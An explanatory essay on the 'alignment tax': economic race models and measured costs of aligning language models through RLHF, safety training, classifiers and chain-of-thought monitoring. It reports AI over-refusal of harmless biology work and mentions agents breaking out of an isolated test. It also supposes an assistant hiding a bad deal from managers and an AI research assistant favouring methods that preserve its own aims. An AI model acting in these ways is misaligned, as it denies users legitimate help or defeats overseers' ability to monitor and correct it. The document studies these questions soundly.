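Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance. The exponents *α* and *β* determine how fast each grows with computing power, and *θ* determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a large safety tax. *θ* can also be negative, as it may be for self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two-thirds of the time.

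If a developer multiplies all its computing power by a number *k* and splits it in the same proportions as before, the *X*ₛ term multiplies safety by *k*^*α*, while the extra performance divides it by *k*^(*θβ*). Safety therefore changes by a factor of *k*^(*α* − *θβ*), and rises only if *α* > *θβ*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and then quadruples its computing power. If *θ* is 0.5, safety grows by a factor of 1.41 and the chance rises to about 93 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, safety shrinks by the same factor and the chance falls to about 86 percent.

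Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when identical developers compete and adjust to one another. Cheaper computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if *α* > *θβ*, and less likely if *α* < *θβ*. They solved many cases by computer but did not prove the result, so they described their claims as robust observations about the model. If they are right, reducing *θ* not only makes one system safer but can also change whether the general fall in the price of computing power makes the world safer or more dangerous.

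Nobody has good estimates of these exponents for the systems that matter most. There is a lot of evidence that performance improves with computing power roughly as the model assumes, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that there was far less such evidence for safety. The model also has only one input. If safety depends mainly on a few experienced people, cheap computing power will help performance more than *α* and *β* alone would suggest.

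They also asked whether somebody who wants to reduce the risk should subsidize a particular developer. If performance matters only for winning, a large enough subsidy always works in the model. The favored developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about winning, and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This can fail if performance is also valuable for its own sake, since even a developer without rivals would then want more of it. A small subsidy can do harm, because it may leave the rivals close enough to compete and make them cut corners on safety to keep up.

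Helping whichever developer cares most about safety doesn't always make the world safer either. When two developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, giving cheaper computing power to the less worried one can be safer. That developer then feels less pressure, while the more worried one keeps most of its precautions even after it falls behind. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an essay from the same project, suggests that this result may depend on assuming that losers can cause disasters too. In the 2013 model a team that can't win gives up, but here it keeps working and may try something riskier. Jensen and colleagues did find one case in which it is better to help the more safety-conscious developer. This happens when only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy.

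Given these results, subsidies look like a promising way to get developers to accept the alignment tax only if they come with conditions. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, suggests giving discounts to developers who pass a safety audit, so that they gain from being safe and not just from being chosen for a subsidy. The results in favor of one dominant developer also need a caveat, because the model counts disasters but leaves out what an unrivaled company or state might do with its power.

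### Risk compensation

In the 2013 model, a lower tax was never bad, but that result changes if developers can use better safety methods to build more powerful systems instead of safer ones. Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies the idea to AI. If researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and told every company and government about it, the systems in use several years later could still be just as risky as before. In a model that Trager and several colleagues developed, this can happen because each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. The discovery makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a company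 build a more capable system at its old level of risk, and competition pushes companies to do that.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a similar result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces overall risk less than one would expect, or even increases it, because more states then choose to deploy them.

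A developer without rivals can do the same thing. Suppose it chooses how capable to make a system, *C*. It gets *C* + 1 if it avoids a disaster and 0 otherwise, so not building the system (*C* = 0) is worth 1. The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety research it can use. The developer does best with *C* = *S* − 1, or with no system if *S* is 1 or less.

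| Safety research *S* | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster | The same if *C* can't exceed 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

In the third column, more safety research makes a disaster more likely, even though the developer understands the risks perfectly and benefits from each increase in research. With no safety research, it would have built nothing. Aviation may have followed a similar pattern. If airplanes still crashed as often as the earliest ones did, hardly anyone would fly, and far fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

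Further safety work did make each flight much safer, and the last column may explain why. Once a developer can't gain anything by making the system more capable, it has no reason to trade the extra safety for capability. An airline saves very little by flying recklessly, so passengers get almost all the benefit of a safety improvement. A racing driver can still win by going slightly faster, which may be why studies of stock-car racing have found a large compensating effect, while many studies of ordinary drivers have found little or none.

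Risk compensation should therefore be weakest when developers are already building the most capable systems they can, whatever the danger. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies don't care about safety. Such companies are already at the limit of performance, so a safer method can only make their systems safer. If companies are holding back because of the danger, a small discovery may just lead them to stop holding back, and it might take a large one to reduce the total risk. In 2015, Christiano had advised technical researchers to aim for a small efficiency gap, not just a smaller one, and this gives them a different reason to do so.

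The worst case, in which safety research raises the total risk, also depends on the use of exp(−*C*/*S*). Under this formula, doubling *S* lets the developer double *C* at the same risk, however capable the system already is. A method that works only on today's systems wouldn't allow that. Modeling Cooperation considers the worst case highly unlikely in practice, partly because it would require a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Developers also take time to react, so the world may be safer for a while even if they eventually use up the whole benefit.

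Unlike research that makes a system less dangerous, research that shows how dangerous it is gives the developer a reason to be more careful, as when a test reveals a hidden aim. A law that limits *C* stops the developer from responding to extra safety by building a more capable system. So if risk compensation is strong, the case for governance improves as the tax falls, at least until the tax gets close to zero. The threshold model leaves this out because it covers only whether developers choose the aligned system, and assumes they would otherwise have built an equally powerful one.

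### Cheaper, better or sooner

All these models put the alignment tax on a single scale, such as a score or an amount of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (AI Impacts, 2020) separates three ways an aligned system can lose to an unaligned one. It may do its tasks less well (performance), cost more to build or run (cost), or arrive later (date). Which matters most depends on how the competition between the two systems goes.

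He sketched three scenarios to show this. In the first, a very fast takeoff gives the owner of a single AI system control of the future. A rival system that would be twice as capable for half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In the second, billions of AI systems take over the economy across several decades. Delays hardly matter, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost spread most widely. In the third, a few powerful factions spend almost a decade on propaganda, alliances and betrayals. The cleverest faction can beat a richer one, so having the most capable AI advisers matters most, even if they are expensive.

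The same alignment method can therefore have a small tax in one scenario and a prohibitive one in another. Kokotajlo thought that training AI to have human values would probably take a long time to get right but reduce performance only slightly afterwards, which suits the gradual scenario. Amplification, the method Christiano worked on, might be ready sooner but produce systems that are more expensive and less capable. That could be good enough in the sudden scenario, where a system only has to reach the point where it starts improving itself. A third method, training AI to avoid having a large impact on the world, might be cheap and quick, but it would be useless to a faction whose advisers are supposed to change the course of events. Kokotajlo's reasoning matters more than these judgments, which he called "mere hot takes".

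Willingness to pay also has several parts. A company might accept a 30 percent higher bill but refuse a delay of 100 days, or accept the delay but refuse the higher bill if its closest rival is a year behind. This makes *T* ≤ *W* harder to apply than it looks, because it requires putting a dollar value on a day of delay, and that value would be very different in a fast race than in a slow market.

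Kokotajlo had started from a more general worry that in any contest with unaligned AI, some competitor will be willing to sacrifice things that people value and should gain an advantage by doing so. He thought the advantage might be small, in which case it would matter only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance. A contest that rewards speed gives competitors less time to strip away everything of value, but it also leaves less time for alignment. He suggested that people should perhaps hope for something in between.

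In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared the trade-off between safety and capability in an advanced AI system to a dial, with "more safe but less capable" at one end and the opposite at the other. He disliked such dials but thought they were inevitable, so he argued that researchers should ask how bad a proposal's dial is and how to limit the damage, rather than reject the proposal just for having one.

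The bicycle company's managers can choose how much its purchasing assistant may spend without approval, such as $1,000 or $1 million. With the higher limit, the assistant gets more deals done but can make larger mistakes, however well its developers have aligned it. The managers could also choose to test each new version for a month or for a day.

If Byrnes is right, developers can approach but not reach the top row of the threshold table, where alignment is free. They also have to keep paying the tax, because a company can buy the aligned assistant and then turn the dial a little further each time a competitor gets ahead. This is a reason to keep some governance even when the tax is very low, though a small tax should need much less of it.

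The argument is strongest as a comparison with the best unsafe system anybody could build, but the actual alternatives may be worse. Managers who can't trust an assistant may refuse to give it a budget, so over some range of safety levels, making it safer can also make it more useful to them. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, *θ* can be negative over that range. But it would be surprising if the most profitable level were also the safest, particularly when other people bear most of the risk.

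A commenter on Byrnes's argument objected that a low tax shouldn't be the only goal, because selfish owners in a race might turn the dial the wrong way even if the tax was low. The commenter wanted outsiders to be able to check the dial's setting so that somebody could enforce it. Byrnes agreed that this would help and added it to his essay, but he saw it as a separate advantage and still wanted a low tax. Outside checks would mean that safety no longer depended on the owner's good will, but owners would still have a strong reason to fight the rule if the tax was high.

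### A tax that rises and falls

People sometimes describe alignment as a problem to solve and sometimes as a permanent tax. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt reconciled these views with "safety tax functions", in which the tax varies with how capable a technology is.

Some safety problems have a solution that takes little further effort to apply. Once engineers knew how to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings. Other problems keep growing. Computer security needs constant work because new systems give attackers new ways in. Many problems are in between, and need a large effort to find the main solution and a smaller continuing effort afterwards.

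Cotton-Barratt measured capability and safety by the total work invested in each. The tax at a given level of capability is the safety work that level requires, divided by the work invested in capability. As capability increases, the tax for a problem with a permanent solution rises and then falls toward zero, while the tax for a problem that always needs more safety work levels off above zero. He expected the tax for a typical technology to peak and then settle at a lower long-run level.

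Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have spent $10 billion on making AI more capable and need to have spent $1 billion on safety, which is a tax of 10 percent. When they have spent $20 billion on capability, they need to have spent $6 billion on safety, or 30 percent. At $100 billion they need $8 billion, or 8 percent. A developer that always spends 10 percent as much on safety as on capability is safe at $10 billion and at $100 billion, but at $20 billion it has spent only $2 billion on safety, $4 billion less than it needs. If the requirement rises evenly from there, the developer will not catch up until it has spent about $73 billion on capability.

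To stay safe the whole way, this developer would have to spend $5 billion on safety while it spends the second $10 billion on capability, or start early and have most of the $6 billion in place before it needs it. After the peak, another $2 billion is enough for the next $80 billion of capability spending.

The average tax is therefore a poor guide to whether developers will cope with it. They have to bear the tax at its peak, so the peak's height matters a great deal. Its length matters too, because rival companies or governments may be able to keep up an unusual effort for six months but not for ten years. After the peak, they still have to bear the tax's long-run level. So a campaign that gets developers to accept a 30 percent tax for two years could do more good than one that gets them to accept 15 percent forever.

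Cotton-Barratt thought that the tax for AI would probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems can do less damage, and people are more likely to notice and correct their mistakes. Much stronger systems are more dangerous, but by the time they arrive, AI may have done an enormous amount of safety research. Systems in between could cause a catastrophe before AI had done much of this research. If people can't trust the AI that does the research, the tax might keep rising instead.

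He also thought AI's safety tax was unusually changeable, because particular advances in AI could alter the trade-offs. An AI that is very good at finding hidden aims in other systems could lower the tax on everything built after it, while one that is very good at designing more powerful systems could bring the peak closer. The order in which developers gain these abilities might matter as much as how much they spend.

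His graphs can show several curves, each for a different acceptable level of risk. The curves lie close together for a well-understood technology, since a little more redundancy makes it much safer, but they may be far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is. One researcher might expect the tax to peak at 5 percent and another at 300 percent, and experience with weaker systems may not show who is right. A developer that has accepted a 10 percent tax for years without trouble may conclude that 10 percent is enough when it has not reached the peak yet.

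## What alignment has cost in language models, 2021 to 2026

Language models gave researchers their first chance to measure an alignment tax. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. After this stage, it isn't yet an assistant. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it answered with more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. Developers then train the model to do what people ask, and they can compare its abilities before and after this training.

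Jan Leike, who helped lead this work at OpenAI, split the cost into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- The performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment.
- The development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

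Leike suggested measuring lost performance in computing power. If the aligned model needs *T* percent more computing power when it runs to match the unaligned one, the tax is *T* percent. One way to use that extra power is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. Writing two answers to every question is a 100 percent tax. Leike gave a figure of 40 percent for writing four answers to a tenth of all questions, but by his own rule the tax is 30 percent, because the model would have written one of the four anyway.

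He thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. It would be useful to compare the measurements with that figure, but most are in points lost on tests, which are hard to convert into a percentage tax. A model that has lost five points might recover them by answering each question a second time, or it might never recover them, however much extra computation it uses.

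### From a prompt to human feedback

The simplest method is to leave the model unchanged and put text in front of each question. Askell, Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic, another AI company, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a stricter definition than Christiano's. Their text was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much care.

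They tested the text on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. On two tests of writing short computer programs, the smaller models did significantly worse when the text came before the problem, presumably because it interfered with the task. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, models of every size scored slightly lower with the text, but the layout of the test questions affected the scores much more.

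A model also has to process those 4,600 words every time someone asks it something. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a copy to answer without the text as the original would with it. People comparing the two preferred the original about 53 percent of the time, so the copy was slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive kinds of alignment might still carry an alignment tax.

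OpenAI used a more intensive kind on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, whose co-authors included Christiano and Leike, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Contractors rank them, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
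3. The first model answers about 31,000 more requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models it called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, but it had become worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing the kind of text used in pretraining into the reinforcement learning step, so that the model kept training on what it had learned earlier.

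These scores are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. In the "with examples" rows, each prompt included a few solved examples before the question. Each test has its own scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64 | 44 | 60 |
| The same, with examples | 70 | 52 | 70 |
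| Reading with counting and comparing (DROP) | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| The same, with examples | 35 | 28 | 33 |
| Translation from French to English | 39 | 24 | 34 |
| The same, with examples | 40 | 27 | 37 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78 | 74 | 81 |
| The same, with examples | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The mixing helped everywhere, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. On DROP with no examples in the prompt, however, the mixing recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost.

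The mixing doubled the training time, so OpenAI lowered the performance tax partly by raising the development tax. It may also have undone some of the alignment, which would make the lower performance tax less impressive. On a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the basic version of GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 percent of the time. RLHF alone raised this to 75 percent, but RLHF with the original text mixed in reached only 69 percent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their fix could make some undesirable behavior more likely, because the original text contains examples of it.

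OpenAI's final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the whole development cost was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, a higher share because he also counted the researchers, software and contractors. He expected most of that cost to stay the same for a model ten times larger, so its share should fall as models get more expensive, unless companies choose to spend more on alignment.

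Leike also wrote that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but that OpenAI could by then align a new model fairly well in three, because it could reuse much of the data and code. Yudkowsky had predicted that alignment would add at least 50 percent to a project's time. Nine months meets that minimum only if the careless version of the project takes 18 months or less, and three months only if it takes six months or less. This isn't a fair test of his prediction, though, since he was talking about AI far more dangerous than InstructGPT.

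### Adding harmlessness

InstructGPT usually helped with harmful requests. When somebody asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested picking a quiet corner and taking small items. So its alignment tax came from making the model helpful, and didn't include any tax from making it refuse.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to be both helpful and harmless. In some conversations, people asked the models for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer. After RLHF, the small models did worse than before on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained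 no solved examples, and equally well when it did. The paper gives an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms a model's abilities.

They also warned that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 is more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model in this experiment and still lost points on HellaSwag after RLHF alone, while Anthropic's large models gained. The two companies used different data and training recipes, and many of their other tests differed. These results don't show that the tax disappears above a certain size.

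Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, particularly in larger models. But ordinary tests of knowledge or reading contain no requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so a model can lose no points on them and still refuse customers' legitimate questions.

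### Reasoning models

The next big change was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Safety Tax* (2025) found a much higher performance tax in these models. Huang, Hu and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests.

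The researchers tried two sets of training examples, one with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal and the other with long reasoning about each request. They then gave the models three tests of mathematics and science, and 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Average score on the reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
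| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. This training took ten minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was close to zero, but the performance tax was very large. Training on the longer examples lowered the model's score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

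One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so a 10-point loss there is three problems. The 500-problem mathematics test is better evidence. The score there fell from 91.6 to 48.8 percent with short refusals, but only to 87.4 percent with long reasoning.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models and got mixed results with the long examples. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1 point on science questions, but its harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. The loss may have been small because the examples came from a related model and so resembled its own reasoning. The other model lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

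Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training. But the method was crude, because the safety training contained no ordinary mathematics and so nothing in it rewarded the model for keeping its old skills. OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem in 2022 by mixing in earlier training material, and DeepSeek had said the final stage of its own training improved harmlessness and reasoning together. The result shows that careless safety training can greatly weaken a model's existing skills, but a competent developer should be able to do better.

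Later work has looked for ways to do that. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or using shorter chains of thought in the safety examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) picks examples of moderate difficulty and gives rewards that a program can verify. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), merging models worked best in an early comparison, but even the better methods left a slight loss of general performance.

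*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial text to the pretraining data to give the model better tendencies before it receives any feedback. It reports a marginal effect on general abilities. It also counts difficulty of use as part of the tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training.

Most of these papers measure the tax against the same model before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, compares the model's scores on general tests before and after that training. This can understate the tax as Christiano's framework defines it, because his comparison is with the unaligned system that somebody could have built instead. If a developer spends three months on safety training while a competitor spends them making a similar model better at mathematics, the aligned model ends up behind even if its own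 scores haven't dropped.

### The price of filters

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put filters around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built such filters at Anthropic to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote down which kinds of content were allowed and forbidden, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it before it is finished.

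Anthropic then invited 405 people to break an early version, offering rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version refused far too many ordinary requests. An improved version blocked more than 95 percent of artificial attacks, compared with 14 percent for a model without filters. The improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model.

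By Leike's standard, 23.7 percent would be a serious handicap, but the figure fell quickly. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about faster hardware for this sort of checking, reports that Anthropic's later checks used roughly 1 percent of computing power on one model's traffic and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month on another's.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains where much of the saving came from. A model computes many intermediate values while it answers, and a very simple formula, called a linear probe, can read signs of dangerous content from them with almost no extra computation. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a separate classifier. On conversations related to weapons, this combination could be more robust than a small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing power.

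The fall from 23.7 to 1 percent depends partly on the cost of the model Anthropic was protecting. A filter that costs one cent per conversation is a 10 percent tax on a model that costs ten cents, but only a 1 percent tax on one that costs a dollar. *Exstill* points out that with two-stage checking, the stronger classifier never sees a dangerous request if the cheaper first check misses it.

An average refusal rate can also hide large costs for particular people. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Sometimes the models refused to engage at all:

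| Model | Refused to judge toxins | Refused to judge harmless sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

A biologist using Sonnet 5 for such work would find it useless more than a third of the time, even if it rarely refuses the general public. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, so most of Sonnet 5's extra refusals seem to have added very little safety. Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage, but it let through every toxin and stopped only one harmless sequence, so its low refusal rate is not evidence of a low alignment tax.

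Strictly speaking, none of this is a cost of intent alignment. A filter stops a model from giving somebody a recipe for nerve gas but doesn't change what the model is trying to do, so it belongs with Bostrom's boxes and tripwires. A model that refuses a request isn't trying to do what the user wants, so it can only be aligned with the developer or whoever else decided that it should refuse. The economics are the same, though, because developers pay for filters and a competitor without them saves money.

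### Watching what a model does and thinks

Developers can use the same kind of tool to monitor the model itself for misbehavior. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, such as running programs or searching the web, and says that this has a "significant compute cost". That is much less precise than Anthropic's figures, but it suggests that monitoring for misaligned actions takes more compute than screening for forbidden topics. A single message can reveal that someone is asking about nerve gas, but a monitor may need to follow hours of an agent's work to tell whether it is misbehaving.

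A monitor is much more effective if it can read the model's reasoning. Suppose the bicycle company's assistant writes in its chain of thought that it will hide a bad deal from the managers. A monitor could catch that before the assistant acts. But developers can easily spoil this evidence. If they penalize the assistant for writing such thoughts, it may stop having them or just stop writing them down. Training that rewards only correct answers can also make the reasoning shorter and stranger until nobody can follow it.

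OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. The developer might have to skip some training that would improve the model, or use a model that reasons at greater length and so costs more to run. Customers can see a lower score on a mathematics test but not the benefit of readable reasoning, because they mostly see only the final answer. A company under pressure would therefore probably stop making these sacrifices early. OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable. That alone doesn't show that the company refused to make the sacrifices, because keeping the reasoning readable may also have come to require larger ones.

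A drop in monitorability also makes other safeguards more expensive. If a model's written reasoning no longer reveals a hidden plan, developers need more checks on its actions, or tools that look inside the network. So a company that avoids the monitorability tax on one model may spend more on monitoring later.

### Can the tax be negative?

Alignment sometimes makes a model better, which Leike called a negative performance tax and others call an alignment windfall. In the clearest case, people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger and so costs far more to run. On Leike's measure, that tax is close to the most negative possible. He pointed out that pretrained models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help people, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained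 model of similar size.

This is some support for Christiano's optimistic guess of 2015 that alignment would come along with usefulness.

But in 2026 a company's competitors all use human feedback too, so no company is deciding between a helpful assistant and a raw pretrained model. Suppose customers will pay $1 for a batch of answers from a pretrained model, $10 for the same batch from a model trained only to be helpful, and $9.50 from one that is helpful but sometimes refuses. The $9.50 is a large gain over the pretrained model, but companies in a race need to compare it with the $10 their competitors can charge, which makes the alignment tax 5 percent.

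Leike saw something like this with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, whose cautious safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. More people adopted its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. He noted that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

Researchers can get closer to the right comparison by removing refusals from a finished model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this with models from four families to compare the alignment tax across languages. It removes a single direction in the network's activations that controls refusal, which leaves most other abilities in place. Because the altered copy is still a trained assistant, it is a fairer stand-in for a reckless competitor's model than a pretrained model would be. But the comparison covers only the part of the tax that comes from refusing, and any hidden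 aim in the model would remain in both copies.

Windfalls also matter less than they may seem to when deciding what to work on. Companies will adopt a method anyway if it improves their products, so an extra safety researcher may only speed up adoption by a few months. The same researcher could make more difference by working on a method with an alignment tax of 20 percent that nobody will use until the tax falls to 2 percent.

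### Paying a high tax on a few tasks

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen (2026) argues that if some safeguards remain very expensive, developers could save them for the work that needs them most. If a safeguard makes an action cost 100 times as much, but only one action in 1,000 needs it, the whole system costs about 10 percent more. Gooen thinks the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that a competitor without them will charge less, assumes that a developer pays the tax on every action.

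The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a separate, more heavily vetted model. Gooen suggests that some critical tasks are fairly obvious, such as work on a major company database or on building the next AI model. Gooen also suggests that companies can arrange their work to limit who handles the dangerous steps, as they already do when they give only some employees access to the bank account.

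The overall cost depends heavily on the share of tasks that are dangerous. In his summary, Gooen refers to less than 1 percent. At exactly 1 percent, a hundredfold cost on those tasks would roughly double the system's total cost, while a tenfold cost would add 9 percent. Even the 10 percent in Gooen's own example is at the level Leike thought might be prohibitive. The argument therefore works for a tenfold tax on rare tasks, or a hundredfold tax on extremely rare ones.

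Somebody also has to recognize the dangerous tasks. If the sorting finds nine out of ten, and the tasks are equally dangerous, the system keeps at least a tenth of its original risk however good the expensive agent is. Gooen accepts that the idea would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but he doesn't expect that. A commenter objected that companies already run classifiers on every request. Gooen answered that those mainly block directly hazardous questions, whereas he meant ordinary work in which a mistake would be disastrous.

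Gooen's proposal is most convincing for mistakes of that kind. It is harder to apply to an agent with a bad aim, which can turn a routine task into a dangerous one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a supposedly isolated test, which a company might easily have given to a cheap agent. A cheap agent with no access to anything important can't make a routine task dangerous, so restricting access, as Gooen suggests, probably matters more than predicting which tasks are critical.

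### Letting AI do the alignment research

Alignment research could become cheaper if AI did most of it. Leike argued that a high performance tax would matter much less for this work, since an AI that does alignment research isn't competing for customers. Suppose the research needed to align a new model would cost 1 percent of the model's development cost if unaligned AI could do it. If using aligned AI carries a 1,000 percent tax, the research would cost 11 percent instead, which may be affordable. With a 10,000 percent tax, it would cost about as much as developing the model.

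Leike added that the tax on each new model must not be much higher than on the one before, or the increases will compound from generation to generation. If there is a permanent solution, humanity only needs to be able to raise enough money to find it in time, and reducing the tax further just saves money.

Anthropic's work on automated alignment research in August 2026 is a step toward testing this. Whether it lowers the development tax depends heavily on how much labor it takes to check the AI's work. A hypothetical team spends $100 million on aligning each new model, and an AI could do nine-tenths of that work for $10 million. People would do the last tenth for another $10 million. If checking the AI's part takes a third as much labor as doing it would have, that adds $30 million, for a total of $50 million. If checking takes as much labor as doing the work, it adds $90 million, and the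 total is $110 million, which is more than the team spent without the AI.

Experiments with a clear score should be easy to check. For example, an AI might try hundreds of ways to reduce wrong refusals, and people would only need to confirm that the best one works on new requests. An argument that a method will also work on much more capable systems is harder to check, and people need this kind of research most. People would also have to trust the AI not to favor methods that leave its own aims unchanged.

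Even large savings won't lower the relative cost of alignment if AI makes capabilities work cheaper at the same rate. Leike was more concerned about time. If alignment can't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, and he expected that to be very difficult to coordinate.

### Prices for methods that may not be enough

By 2026, some developers could make models helpful at a negative alignment tax, and screen for a few kinds of dangerous request at a tax of around 1 percent. These figures are for today's methods. Leike warned that the same techniques will stop working on more capable models at some point, so getting faster at applying them won't necessarily help with future models.

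Human feedback depends on people being able to judge the answers. Even for GPT-3, OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Leike expected developers to need AI help to judge answers to harder tasks, but the infrastructure for doing this well was still being built when he wrote. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

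Another limitation is that the studies measure success by which answers people like, how often a model gives harmful answers, and how many attacks it resists. A system whose only goal is high ratings could do well on all of these, and its measured tax would then cover only good behavior in tests. Christiano's 10 percent and tenfold gaps were about systems that people can rely on, so a low figure for RLHF or a filter doesn't yet show which of those gaps is closer to the real one.

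Researchers could learn more by measuring the alignment tax on tasks that the judges can't evaluate but experts can. For example, people with no legal training could use AI assistants to supervise a model that drafts contracts, and lawyers could grade the results. The extra computing power and labor needed to match a model that lawyers had supervised directly would be a rough estimate of the tax on going beyond the teacher. The estimate would leave out what a company loses if it finds a problem and has to hold back a finished model.

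## Who has paid, and what made them willing, 2023 to 2026

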